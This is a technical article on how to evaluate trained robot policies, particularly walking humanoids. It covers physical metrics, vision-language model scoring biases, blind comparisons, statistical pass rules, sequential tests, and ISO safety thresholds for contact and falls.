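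A robot standing with bent knees uses no mechanical power because its joints do not move, but its motors still need torque to hold it up, and they heat up. When Fu and colleagues replayed their policies, torque had risen by 6 per cent, while power had fallen by about 43 per cent because the joints turned 35 per cent more slowly. Their formula also lets a joint that brakes at 100 watts cancel one that drives at 100 watts, which can be avoided by adding up the absolute values of each joint's power.

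**Contact force.** When no sensor is available, an engineer can estimate the total vertical force on a body from its mass m and the upward acceleration a of its centre of mass, as *PhyMotion* does:

F = m(g + a)

For a 70-kilogram person accelerating upwards at 5 metres per second squared, this gives 1,037 newtons, or 1.5 times body weight. The estimate combines all contacts, so it cannot distinguish a foot landing on the floor from a hand hitting a table. A simulator can report each contact individually, and the engineer should log contacts with people separately from those with the floor.

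A robot that passes a centimetre from someone has the same collision count, zero, as one that passes a metre away, so clearance is worth measuring too. *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured clearance between the moving parts of robots that language models had designed. One design passed the check for collisions during its motions, but failed once the team subtracted allowances for manufacturing tolerance, tracking error and other uncertainties from the clearance. It makes sense to do the same for a robot's distance to a person. Speed also matters, because a gap of 20 centimetres leaves two seconds to react if the robot approaches at 0.1 metres a second, but 0.2 seconds at 1 metre a second.

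### Appearance and smoothness in PhySA

Vision-language models can score how good a gait looks, but their scores may favor gaits that are less smooth. Fu and colleagues had four models (two versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) rate about 100 clips of a simulated humanoid from 0 to 10. All four tended to give higher scores to clips with higher joint acceleration, with correlations from +0.49 to +0.82 and a mean of +0.66. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models interpret large, energetic movements as confident walking and small, smooth ones as stiffness.

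This explanation is plausible, but the clips came from only two policies, one of which moved about 40 per cent more roughly than the other. Any other visible difference between them, such as posture, could have produced much of the correlation. Another of their experiments also counts against a simple link between roughness and score. Policies trained to keep an upright torso and swing the arms symmetrically had about five to six times the joint acceleration of the PhySA policy, but about the same GPT-4o scores.

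The PhySA reward has separate terms for appearance and smoothness, which can be switched off individually. GPT-4o supplies the appearance term by scoring a 12-frame, 0.4-second clip every 200,000 training steps. The smoothness term consists of physical penalties, which the system can adjust every 2.5 million training steps if progress has stalled or stability has declined. Joint acceleration rose by 136 per cent with only the appearance term and fell by 29.8 per cent with only the smoothness term.

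The rise of 136 per cent is not good evidence that the policy learned the jerky movements that GPT-4o scored higher. A score of 6 adds 0.05 to the reward at every step until the next query, whatever the robot is doing. Like the arbitrary constant in a reward fitted to preferences, this changes only how much the policy gains by staying upright, so it cannot directly reward any particular movement. In the full system, raising the weight on GPT-4o's score from 0.2 to 0.8 made no measurable difference across 30 paired runs. A proper test of whether the policy learns the movements that GPT-4o scores higher would require a reward that scores each clip or moment separately.

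The main result is also uncertain. In a single run, PhySA lowered joint acceleration by 59.5 per cent compared with Prompt2Policy, an earlier method with the same task reward. When the team trained both methods from scratch with three random seeds, the difference was 7.2 per cent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45).

With three seeds per method, PhySA had 26 to 32 per cent lower joint acceleration than the three other methods, and the differences were significant. However, its episodes were 37 to 60 per cent shorter, and even in the main run they lasted only 1.9 seconds on average. An engineer who looked only at joint acceleration would have preferred a policy that kept the robot upright for less time.

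No people rated the clips, so the study does not show whether human viewers also prefer rougher gaits. Its results are still a good reason to measure acceleration separately whenever a vision-language model judges appearance, especially since a simulator can provide the measurement with almost no extra work.

### When a physical metric becomes the reward

A policy trained directly on physical measurements can exploit them too, even when they agree well with human judgements. The combined score in *PhyMotion* assesses whether a generated person's movement is anatomically possible, whether the ground properly supports the person, and whether the forces are plausible. Its three parts agreed with human judgements on about 80 per cent of video pairs on average, compared with 50 to 66 per cent for most earlier metrics.

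The part of the score that concerns forces averages three terms, for joint torque, ground force and effort. The effort term is

max(0, 1 − effort/10,000)

where effort adds up torque multiplied by speed over the whole video. By the paper's formulas, a person who stands perfectly still needs no torque or effort and presses on the ground with exactly their body weight. All three terms then equal 1, the maximum, although the prompt may have asked for a cartwheel.

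The team trained two video generators on the combined score. They also measured Dynamic Degree, a separate score for how much movement a video contains:

| Generator | Combined physical score | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Forcing | 0.871 → 0.902 | 0.631 → 0.411 |
| FastWan | 0.853 → 0.913 | 0.928 → 0.420 |

Movement fell by 35 per cent in one case and 55 per cent in the other. The paper attributes some failures to reward hacking, where the generated people held back or simplified a difficult action. But much of the lost movement may have been jitter. For Causal Forcing, the share of videos that human raters judged too fast or jittery fell from 10 to 4 per cent after training, while the share they judged too slow rose from 3 to 8 per cent. Gemini rated the requested action as fully carried out in 21.5 per cent of videos, up from 13.9 per cent.

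Viewers also preferred the trained generator. Its Elo rating was 68 points higher than before training, which corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of comparisons with the earlier version. Training therefore improved the videos overall but made some of the people in them sluggish. The rise in the physical score alone could not have shown either effect.

A penalty on jerk or power could have a similar effect on the walking humanoid, since the easiest way to reduce both is to hold the arms still. A good independent metric for such a penalty gets worse when the policy takes a shortcut like this. The shoulders' swing angle would shrink if the policy froze the arms, and walking speed would drop if the robot saved power by barely moving.

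### RoboForge's metrics

Methods with different rewards are hard to compare, since a policy may look best only because it is judged on the quantity it was trained to improve. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they compared RoboForge with two alternatives. RoboForge uses a language-model agent that creates a motion for a robot to copy, trains a policy, examines the result and then revises the motion or the reward. One alternative had no motion to copy and revised only the reward, and the other kept the first motion and reward fixed. Neither the reward nor the error in copying a motion is comparable across the three methods.

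They therefore measured four quantities that do not refer to any reward or reference motion:

- **Heading error:** the average angle between the robot's direction and the requested one.
- **Foot slip:** the square root of the average squared speed of feet in contact.
- **Command variation:** the average squared change between successive changes in the joint commands.
- **Joint acceleration:** the square root of the average squared acceleration.

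The simulated tests covered 19 tasks on four robots, with heading and slip measured only on the seven walking tasks. In a separate study, 57 people rated videos of the policies from 1 to 5. Each of them rated some of the tasks, without knowing which method had produced which video:

| Measurement | Reward revised | Motion and reward fixed | RoboForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading error (radians) | 0.035 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
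| Foot slip (m/s) | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| Command variation (rad²) | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 114 | 32 | 22 |
| Viewers' rating | 2.10 | 3.60 | 3.97 |

Li and colleagues used these measurements only for the final comparison, not to choose policies or revise rewards. They kept recording after a robot failed and included unsuccessful rollouts in the averages. An engineer who copies this approach should still check whether the final reward includes a metric before calling that metric independent, because an agent that detects sliding feet may add a slip penalty while revising the reward.

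The physical metrics did not always match the viewers' ratings. On Gorilla, a small robot with four limbs, the policies with a fixed motion had less than half the joint acceleration of RoboForge's, but viewers rated them lower (3.14 against 3.77). One of these policies lost its balance attempting a handstand. On the four-legged Go2, the method that revised only the reward kept the straightest course but received the lowest rating. Each physical value comes from one rollout per task, so small differences mean little.

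### Blind comparisons on real robots

Evaluators in RoboArena's real-robot trials do not know which policy they are watching. Such comparisons work for tasks like pouring or wiping, where nobody has written a formula for success. Researchers have also used the trials' scores to test reward models.

Hiding the policies' identities matters most in borderline cases. An evaluator who knows which policy is new may count a slightly crooked cup as a success for one policy and a failure for the other. Having each evaluator score both policies on the same task also removes some of the differences between evaluators. If one evaluator gives the policies 80 and 60 and another gives them 50 and 30, they are using the scale differently, but both rate the first policy 20 points higher.

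Whether such a comparison is independent depends on where the reward came from. RoboReward's training data include RoboArena scores, so an engineer who trains a policy on RoboReward needs new trials with new judgements to evaluate it. New evaluators may still miss what the earlier ones missed, such as how hard an arm presses on a plate, so blind comparisons work best alongside physical measurements.

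### Repeating the measurements on hardware

A physical measurement from a simulator depends partly on the simulator's settings. When Fu and colleagues retrained policies in the same simulator with a coarser time step of 1/60 of a second, joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold. They attribute this to brief spikes at each contact, which the finer time step had averaged out. When they moved the PhySA policy to a different simulator, with the same robot body and task, its advantage in joint acceleration shrank to 2.2 per cent, within the noise.

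Contact forces are just as sensitive. If a foot and lower leg act like a 2-kilogram mass landing at 1 metre a second, the average force is 400 newtons if they stop in 5 milliseconds and 100 newtons if they stop in 20. In a simulator, the stiffness chosen for the floor largely determines how quickly they stop. A landing that produces low forces in simulation may therefore produce high forces on a concrete floor.

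A hardware demonstration shows that a policy can run on a real robot, but measured trials can reveal much more. Li and colleagues 3D-printed Gorilla and ran its simulated walking and waving policies on the real robot without further training, but they did not report foot slip or joint acceleration there. In the drawer experiments, trials on the real arm showed that the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer far more often there too.

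On a real robot, joint sensors and motor currents provide acceleration, torque and power. Measuring foot sliding and clearance usually requires external cameras, and measuring touch-down force requires a force plate or sensors in the feet. Sensor noise can seriously distort measurements of acceleration and jerk. At 50 readings a second, random errors of 0.001 radians in each joint position create an apparent acceleration of about 6 radians per second squared, more than a quarter of RoboForge's average in simulation.

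The engineer should therefore run the initial and trained policies on the same real humanoid, with the same sensors and filtering, and check whether the difference between them has the same sign and a similar size as in simulation. This is more informative than comparing a value from the real robot directly with one from the simulator. Alternating the policies in random order prevents warm motors or a low battery from affecting one more than the other.

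## Deciding whether the policy passes

The engineer now has to decide whether to use the trained humanoid, based on measurements from simulation and hardware. Power, clearance and the number of falls are all calculated with hand-written formulas. It may seem odd to use these formulas to judge whether the new walk is acceptable if another formula failed to capture what people saw at once in the earlier walk.

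### Why a crude measure can serve as a floor

The number of falls would make a bad reward, because a robot that stands still never falls. It works much better as a minimum standard that a policy must meet whatever its reward. The standard only has to detect one kind of bad behaviour, because viewers rank the good walks and would reject a robot that stood still.

Training also never pushed the policy towards shortcuts for meeting the floor. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, gives an example from PhysHOI, which trains a policy to copy recorded handling of objects. PhysHOI's imitation reward is highest if the policy never touches the object, because contact disturbs the copied motion.

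A minimum requirement with the wrong threshold can reject good policies or accept bad ones. In simulation, fingers often sink slightly into the objects they hold. Abuelsamen proposes reporting how often they sink in by more than 2 millimetres, but warns that this limit is only a convention. In recordings of people's grasps, the same kind of measurement gives an average of 3.25 millimetres, so a strict 2-millimetre limit would reject a typical human grasp.

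Floors also don't protect against a harm that nobody measured. The paper on D-Grasp, another system in the survey, reports that objects can become entangled in a simulated hand that overlaps them deeply, which keeps them from falling and raises the success rate. An engineer who measured only success would count this fault as an improvement.

### The pass rule

For comparison, the engineer trains a second policy on the formula alone. It starts from the same initial policy and gets the same number of updates, the same choice of checkpoints and as much tuning. The policy trained with the reward model passes if it meets three conditions:

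1. People who do not know which policy is which prefer it on fresh rollouts.
2. It meets every floor.
3. No kind of failure is more common than under the formula by more than a margin set before the trials.

The comparison policy is necessary because extra training may improve a robot's walk regardless of the reward. The third condition catches failures that a fixed limit would allow. In the hardware drawer trials, the Robometer policies would have passed a limit of 30 per cent on wrong-drawer failures, although training had nearly tripled those failures.

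Each kind of failure needs its own margin, because in a combined score a smoother walk could offset extra falls. Success rates alone can also miss such differences. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that *RoboEval* uses measures of safety and stability that distinguish policies with similar success rates.

The engineer should set the margin by deciding how much extra failure would be tolerable in use. For a robot that takes 100 walks a day, a margin of 2 percentage points means accepting up to two extra falls a day on average. A margin of zero would not work, because no finite number of trials can show that two equally good policies have exactly the same failure rate.

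### An invented example

Suppose the engineer shows people 200 pairs of walks and runs 300 trials of each policy. All the numbers are invented, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Condition | Limit set beforehand | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers prefer the new walk | Whole interval above 50% | 130 of 200 pairs, or 65% (58 to 72%) | Yes |
| Average power | Below 350 watts | 310 watts (304 to 316) | Yes |
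| Passing within 30 cm of a person | At most 1% of walks | 0 of 300 (upper bound 1%) | Yes |
| Increase in falls | Less than 2 points | From 6 to 9 in 300, or +1 point (−1.5 to +3.5) | No |

The falls rose from 2 to 3 per cent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.02 × 0.98/300 + 0.03 × 0.97/300) = 0.0127

and 1.96 standard errors either side of 1 point gives the interval in the table. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the trials are also compatible with 3.5 extra falls per 100 walks, which is well over the margin, so the policy has not passed.

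The rule requires evidence that the new policy is safe. The policy passes if the whole interval lies below 2 points, and has clearly failed if the whole interval lies above. Here the interval includes 2 points, so the engineer needs more evidence. A non-significant increase in falls is not enough to pass the policy, because with only ten trials of each policy, even a large increase would usually be non-significant. If it were enough, the engineer could make a policy more likely to pass by running fewer trials.

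If the fall rates stayed at 2 and 3 per cent, about 1,900 trials of each policy would bring the top of the interval below the margin. If both policies really fall in 2 per cent of walks, about 770 trials of each would give an 80 per cent chance of passing. A simulator can easily run that many. On hardware, the two sets of 770 make 1,540 one-minute trials, which would take about 26 hours, not counting resets and repairs.

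Adding floors also makes it harder for a good policy to pass. A policy with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11 per cent chance of passing them all. The engineer should keep only the floors that matter and plan enough trials for each.

### What a run without failures shows

If a policy fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

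p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 trials without a failure.

The approximation is rougher for small n. Ten trials without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 30 per cent by the rule and 26 per cent by the exact calculation. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 28 per cent for the same case, using the two-sided Wilson interval. *Physical AI* (2026) uses a different two-sided calculation and finds that 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is probably above 83.2 per cent.

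Among the papers in Abuelsamen's survey that reported the number of hardware trials per condition, the most common number was also ten. Nineteen papers that used a real robot did not report how many trials they ran. With few trials, researchers can establish only large differences between policies. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 trials of each policy.

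Running both policies from matched starting positions usually reduces the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 points if the policies get different results on 30 per cent of the starts. He found no published figure to support the 30 per cent, so an engineer should estimate the rate from a small pilot.

These calculations all assume that the trials, or the matched pairs, are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a simulated factory test in which each job starts in whatever state the previous one left. The paper therefore recommends treating a whole run as one observation, or allowing for the dependence between jobs within the run. Similarly, 30 consecutive walks on the same warm motors give less information than 30 spread over several days.

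### Several training runs

Running more trials of one policy measures that policy's behavior more precisely, but not how a policy from a second training run would behave. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark of 14 robot policies, states that its intervals do not account for differences in training. In PhySA, a large reduction in joint acceleration from a single training run mostly disappeared when the team repeated the training.

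Suppose the engineer trains five policies with the same reward but different random seeds, and runs 300 trials of each. They fall 3, 6, 6, 9 and 21 times, or in 3 per cent of walks on average. Two ways of calculating the interval give very different results:

| Unit of analysis | Average fall rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 separate trials | 3% | 2.1 to 3.9% |
| 5 training runs | 3% | 0.1 to 5.9% |

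The first calculation does not account for one policy falling in 7 per cent of its walks. Only the second interval is appropriate for a claim that the reward produces good policies. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) follows this principle in simulation, running 100 rollouts for each of five training seeds but calculating the standard error from the five averages.

An engineer who will deploy one saved policy and never retrain it can judge that policy on its own trials. But if the engineer uses these results to pick the best of the five, the chosen policy needs fresh trials, as a chosen checkpoint does. If the team will retrain the policy for every software update, the run with 21 falls matters because a future version may fall as often. Three runs are enough to reveal a large difference between seeds, but Abuelsamen recommends reporting them as a range because an interval from so few runs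 would mean little.

### Stopping hardware trials early

An engineer who finds no clear result after 300 trials cannot add another 300 and repeat an ordinary significance test, because each extra test increases the risk of a false positive. Testing at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches raises the overall risk to about 14 per cent.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. In STEP, a test by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, the engineer first sets the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, the test declares one policy better or calls for another pair. These are some of its results on real robots:

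| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per condition | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two settings | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |

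The test needs far fewer trials when the difference is obvious. When the difference is small, the test is correctly inconclusive, whereas an engineer comparing the percentages by eye might have concluded that one policy was better.

STEP only uses success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present N-SCORE, which also accepts partial credit and continuous measurements such as smoothness. It starts with X = 1 and updates it after every pair of trials:

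X → X × [1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)]

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The test sets ξ, also between 0 and 1, using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average and has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The engineer can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better, with no more than that risk of error.

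With ξ fixed at 0.5, a trial that only the new policy passes multiplies X by 1.5, and one that only the old policy passes halves it. Eight wins in a row would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. Partial credit speeds this up. If both policies fail but the new one completes 70 per cent of the task and the old one 30 per cent, X still grows by a factor of 1.2. Abuelsamen cites one comparison from this work that took 80 trials when each was scored only as a success or failure, but 18 with a continuous score.

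The same approach can test a margin on falls. For a margin of 2 points, the bracket becomes 1 + ξ × (0.02 − new fall + old fall), where a fall counts as 1 and no fall as 0. If ξ is 1 and neither policy falls, X grows by 2 per cent per pair and passes 20 after 152 pairs, close to the 150 trials that the rule of three gives for 2 per cent. But a single fall by the new policy alone would multiply X by 0.02, so a practical test needs a smaller ξ and more trials. Sequential testing saves far fewer trials on rare failures than on large differences in success.

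Simulated trials can replace some hardware trials, but only if the simulated results are corrected. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones at the same task. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to get valid intervals from a few real trials and many simulated ones. One approach is to run some trials in both settings, measure the simulator's average error and correct the simulated result by that amount. Abuelsamen reports needing up to a quarter fewer hardware trials when simulated and real outcomes correlate strongly, but no fewer when they are unrelated.

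### Where thresholds come from

Safety standards are the obvious source of limits on contact between robots and people. The International Organization for Standardization published the current edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. Part 2 now contains most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on robots that share a workspace with people.

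An annex to Part 2 lists limits for quasi-static contact, where the robot traps part of the body, and for transient contact, where the person can move away. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements of its own. Another annex gives guidance on checking contact in a particular application. Whether an arm is dangerous can depend on whether it is holding a sponge or a knife, so only an application can be validated as collaborative, and ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in this part.

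The contact limits draw on human data. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes searches for injury data and a map of pain thresholds that researchers made with the University of Mainz. A limit on force alone is not enough, because the same push hurts more through a sharp corner. According to the safety firm IBF Solutions, pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

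A draft technical report, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, gives example limits for several kinds of contact, including 0.18 joules per square centimetre for the mildest group of impacts. An arm that acts like a 2-kilogram mass moving at 1 metre a second has 1 joule of kinetic energy. If all of it went into 5 square centimetres of skin, that would be 0.2 joules per square centimetre, slightly over the limit. Slowing the arm to 0.94 metres a second would bring it under. The draft's values may change, but an engineer can use the same calculation to turn a contact limit into a maximum speed near people.

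These standards are much less helpful for a walking humanoid. The ISO (2025) scope statement excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and hazards from the movement of a mobile platform. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) notes that most robot standards assume a fixed or statically stable machine.

ISO is working on a standard for robots that must actively keep their balance, including humanoids and four-legged robots in workplaces closed to the public. In June 2026, ISO listed the first part, ISO/CD 25785-1, as a committee draft under review. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Until it is published, engineers have no finished ISO standard for these robots from which to take an acceptable fall rate.

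Other thresholds have to come from the robot and its intended use. The manufacturer's ratings can supply limits on torque and motor temperature. For foot sliding and touch-down force, the engineer can measure walks that people have already accepted and set the limit just above most of the measured values. The engineer should test each threshold on rollouts already known to be good or bad before using it to judge a policy. If it rejects many of the good ones, as the 2-millimetre limit would for human grasps, the threshold needs changing.

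### What to do when a policy does not pass

The pattern of results usually suggests which earlier step went wrong:

| Result | Likely cause | Step to return to |
|---|---|---|
| The interval includes the margin | Too few trials | Run a new, larger test without retraining |
| The reward rose, but viewers never preferred the new walk | The model misjudges the new behaviour | Collect judgements on the trained policy's rollouts and refit the model |
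| Viewers liked earlier checkpoints better | Overoptimisation | Stop earlier or refit the model during training |
| Success and one kind of failure rose together | The reward favours both | Repair the reward and repeat the check on initial rollouts |
| Both policies miss the same floor | The formula lacks a term or has a wrong weight | Revise the formula |
| Only the new policy misses a floor | The model's score outweighs a formula term | Lower the model's weight or cap its output |
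| The policy passes in simulation but not on hardware | The simulator is inaccurate | Correct its contacts, motors or delays, then retrain |
| Some training runs pass and others do not | Training is unstable | Compare the runs and fix the cause before choosing one |
| Viewers disagree with one another | The question mixes several qualities | Ask about each quality separately |
| A harm appears that no metric recorded | A measurement is missing | Add the measurement and repeat all the trials |

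Once a test result has been used to repair the reward, it is no longer independent evidence that the policy works. If the engineer adds a power penalty because the policy missed the power floor, the next test needs fresh rollouts and a different independent metric, such as walking speed.

Repeated attempts also increase the chance of passing by luck. A test that wrongly passes an unsafe policy 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten equally unsafe policies. The engineer can limit this risk by requiring stronger evidence as the number of attempts grows. *LIBERO-MAX* uses the Holm correction in a similar way, to control the overall risk of a false finding when comparing many policies. The engineer should at least record every attempt, including the failed ones.

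### How safe is safe enough

The engineer should base the limits for each use on the worst plausible outcome and how often the robot will be in a position to cause it. The same 2-point margin on falls may be reasonable on a padded laboratory floor, where a fall means a few minutes' delay and perhaps a broken cover, but reckless beside a person on a staircase, where a fall could cause a permanent injury. Even a fall rate of 0.1 per cent means about one fall every ten days if the robot makes 100 walks a day.

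The limit also depends on whether the harm can be undone. It can be fairly loose for a robot that might put a cup on the wrong shelf, since someone can move the cup. Reloading an old policy after someone is injured prevents the next injury but doesn't help that person. For irreversible harm, a physical barrier or a separate safety function is usually more practical than running thousands more trials. Part 1 of ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) lists safety functions that include monitoring speed limits and limiting stopping distance. If such a function works independently of the policy, it can enforce its limit even when the policy makes a mistake.

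Supervision helps only if the person can notice the problem and stop it in time. If an arm reaches slowly for the wrong drawer, the supervisor can press a button and the arm will stay where it is. But cutting power to a walking humanoid may make it fall, a new hazard that Franklin says the balancing-robot standard has to address. So a supervised trial of a humanoid may need a safety harness or an empty area around the robot as well as a stop button.

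Finally, longer training calls for stronger evidence. At the optimum of training with a KL penalty, no kind of rollout can become more common by a factor greater than

exp(range of total reward / β)

where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward for a whole rollout. If the range is half of β, no failure can become more than 1.65 times as common, so earlier trials of the initial policy still provide useful evidence. If the range is five times β, the bound is 148, and a failure that occurred once in 1,000 walks could become frequent. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the bound does not replace new trials. But a short run with a small, capped arm-swing term can reasonably start supervised use on less evidence than a long run on a reward model alone.
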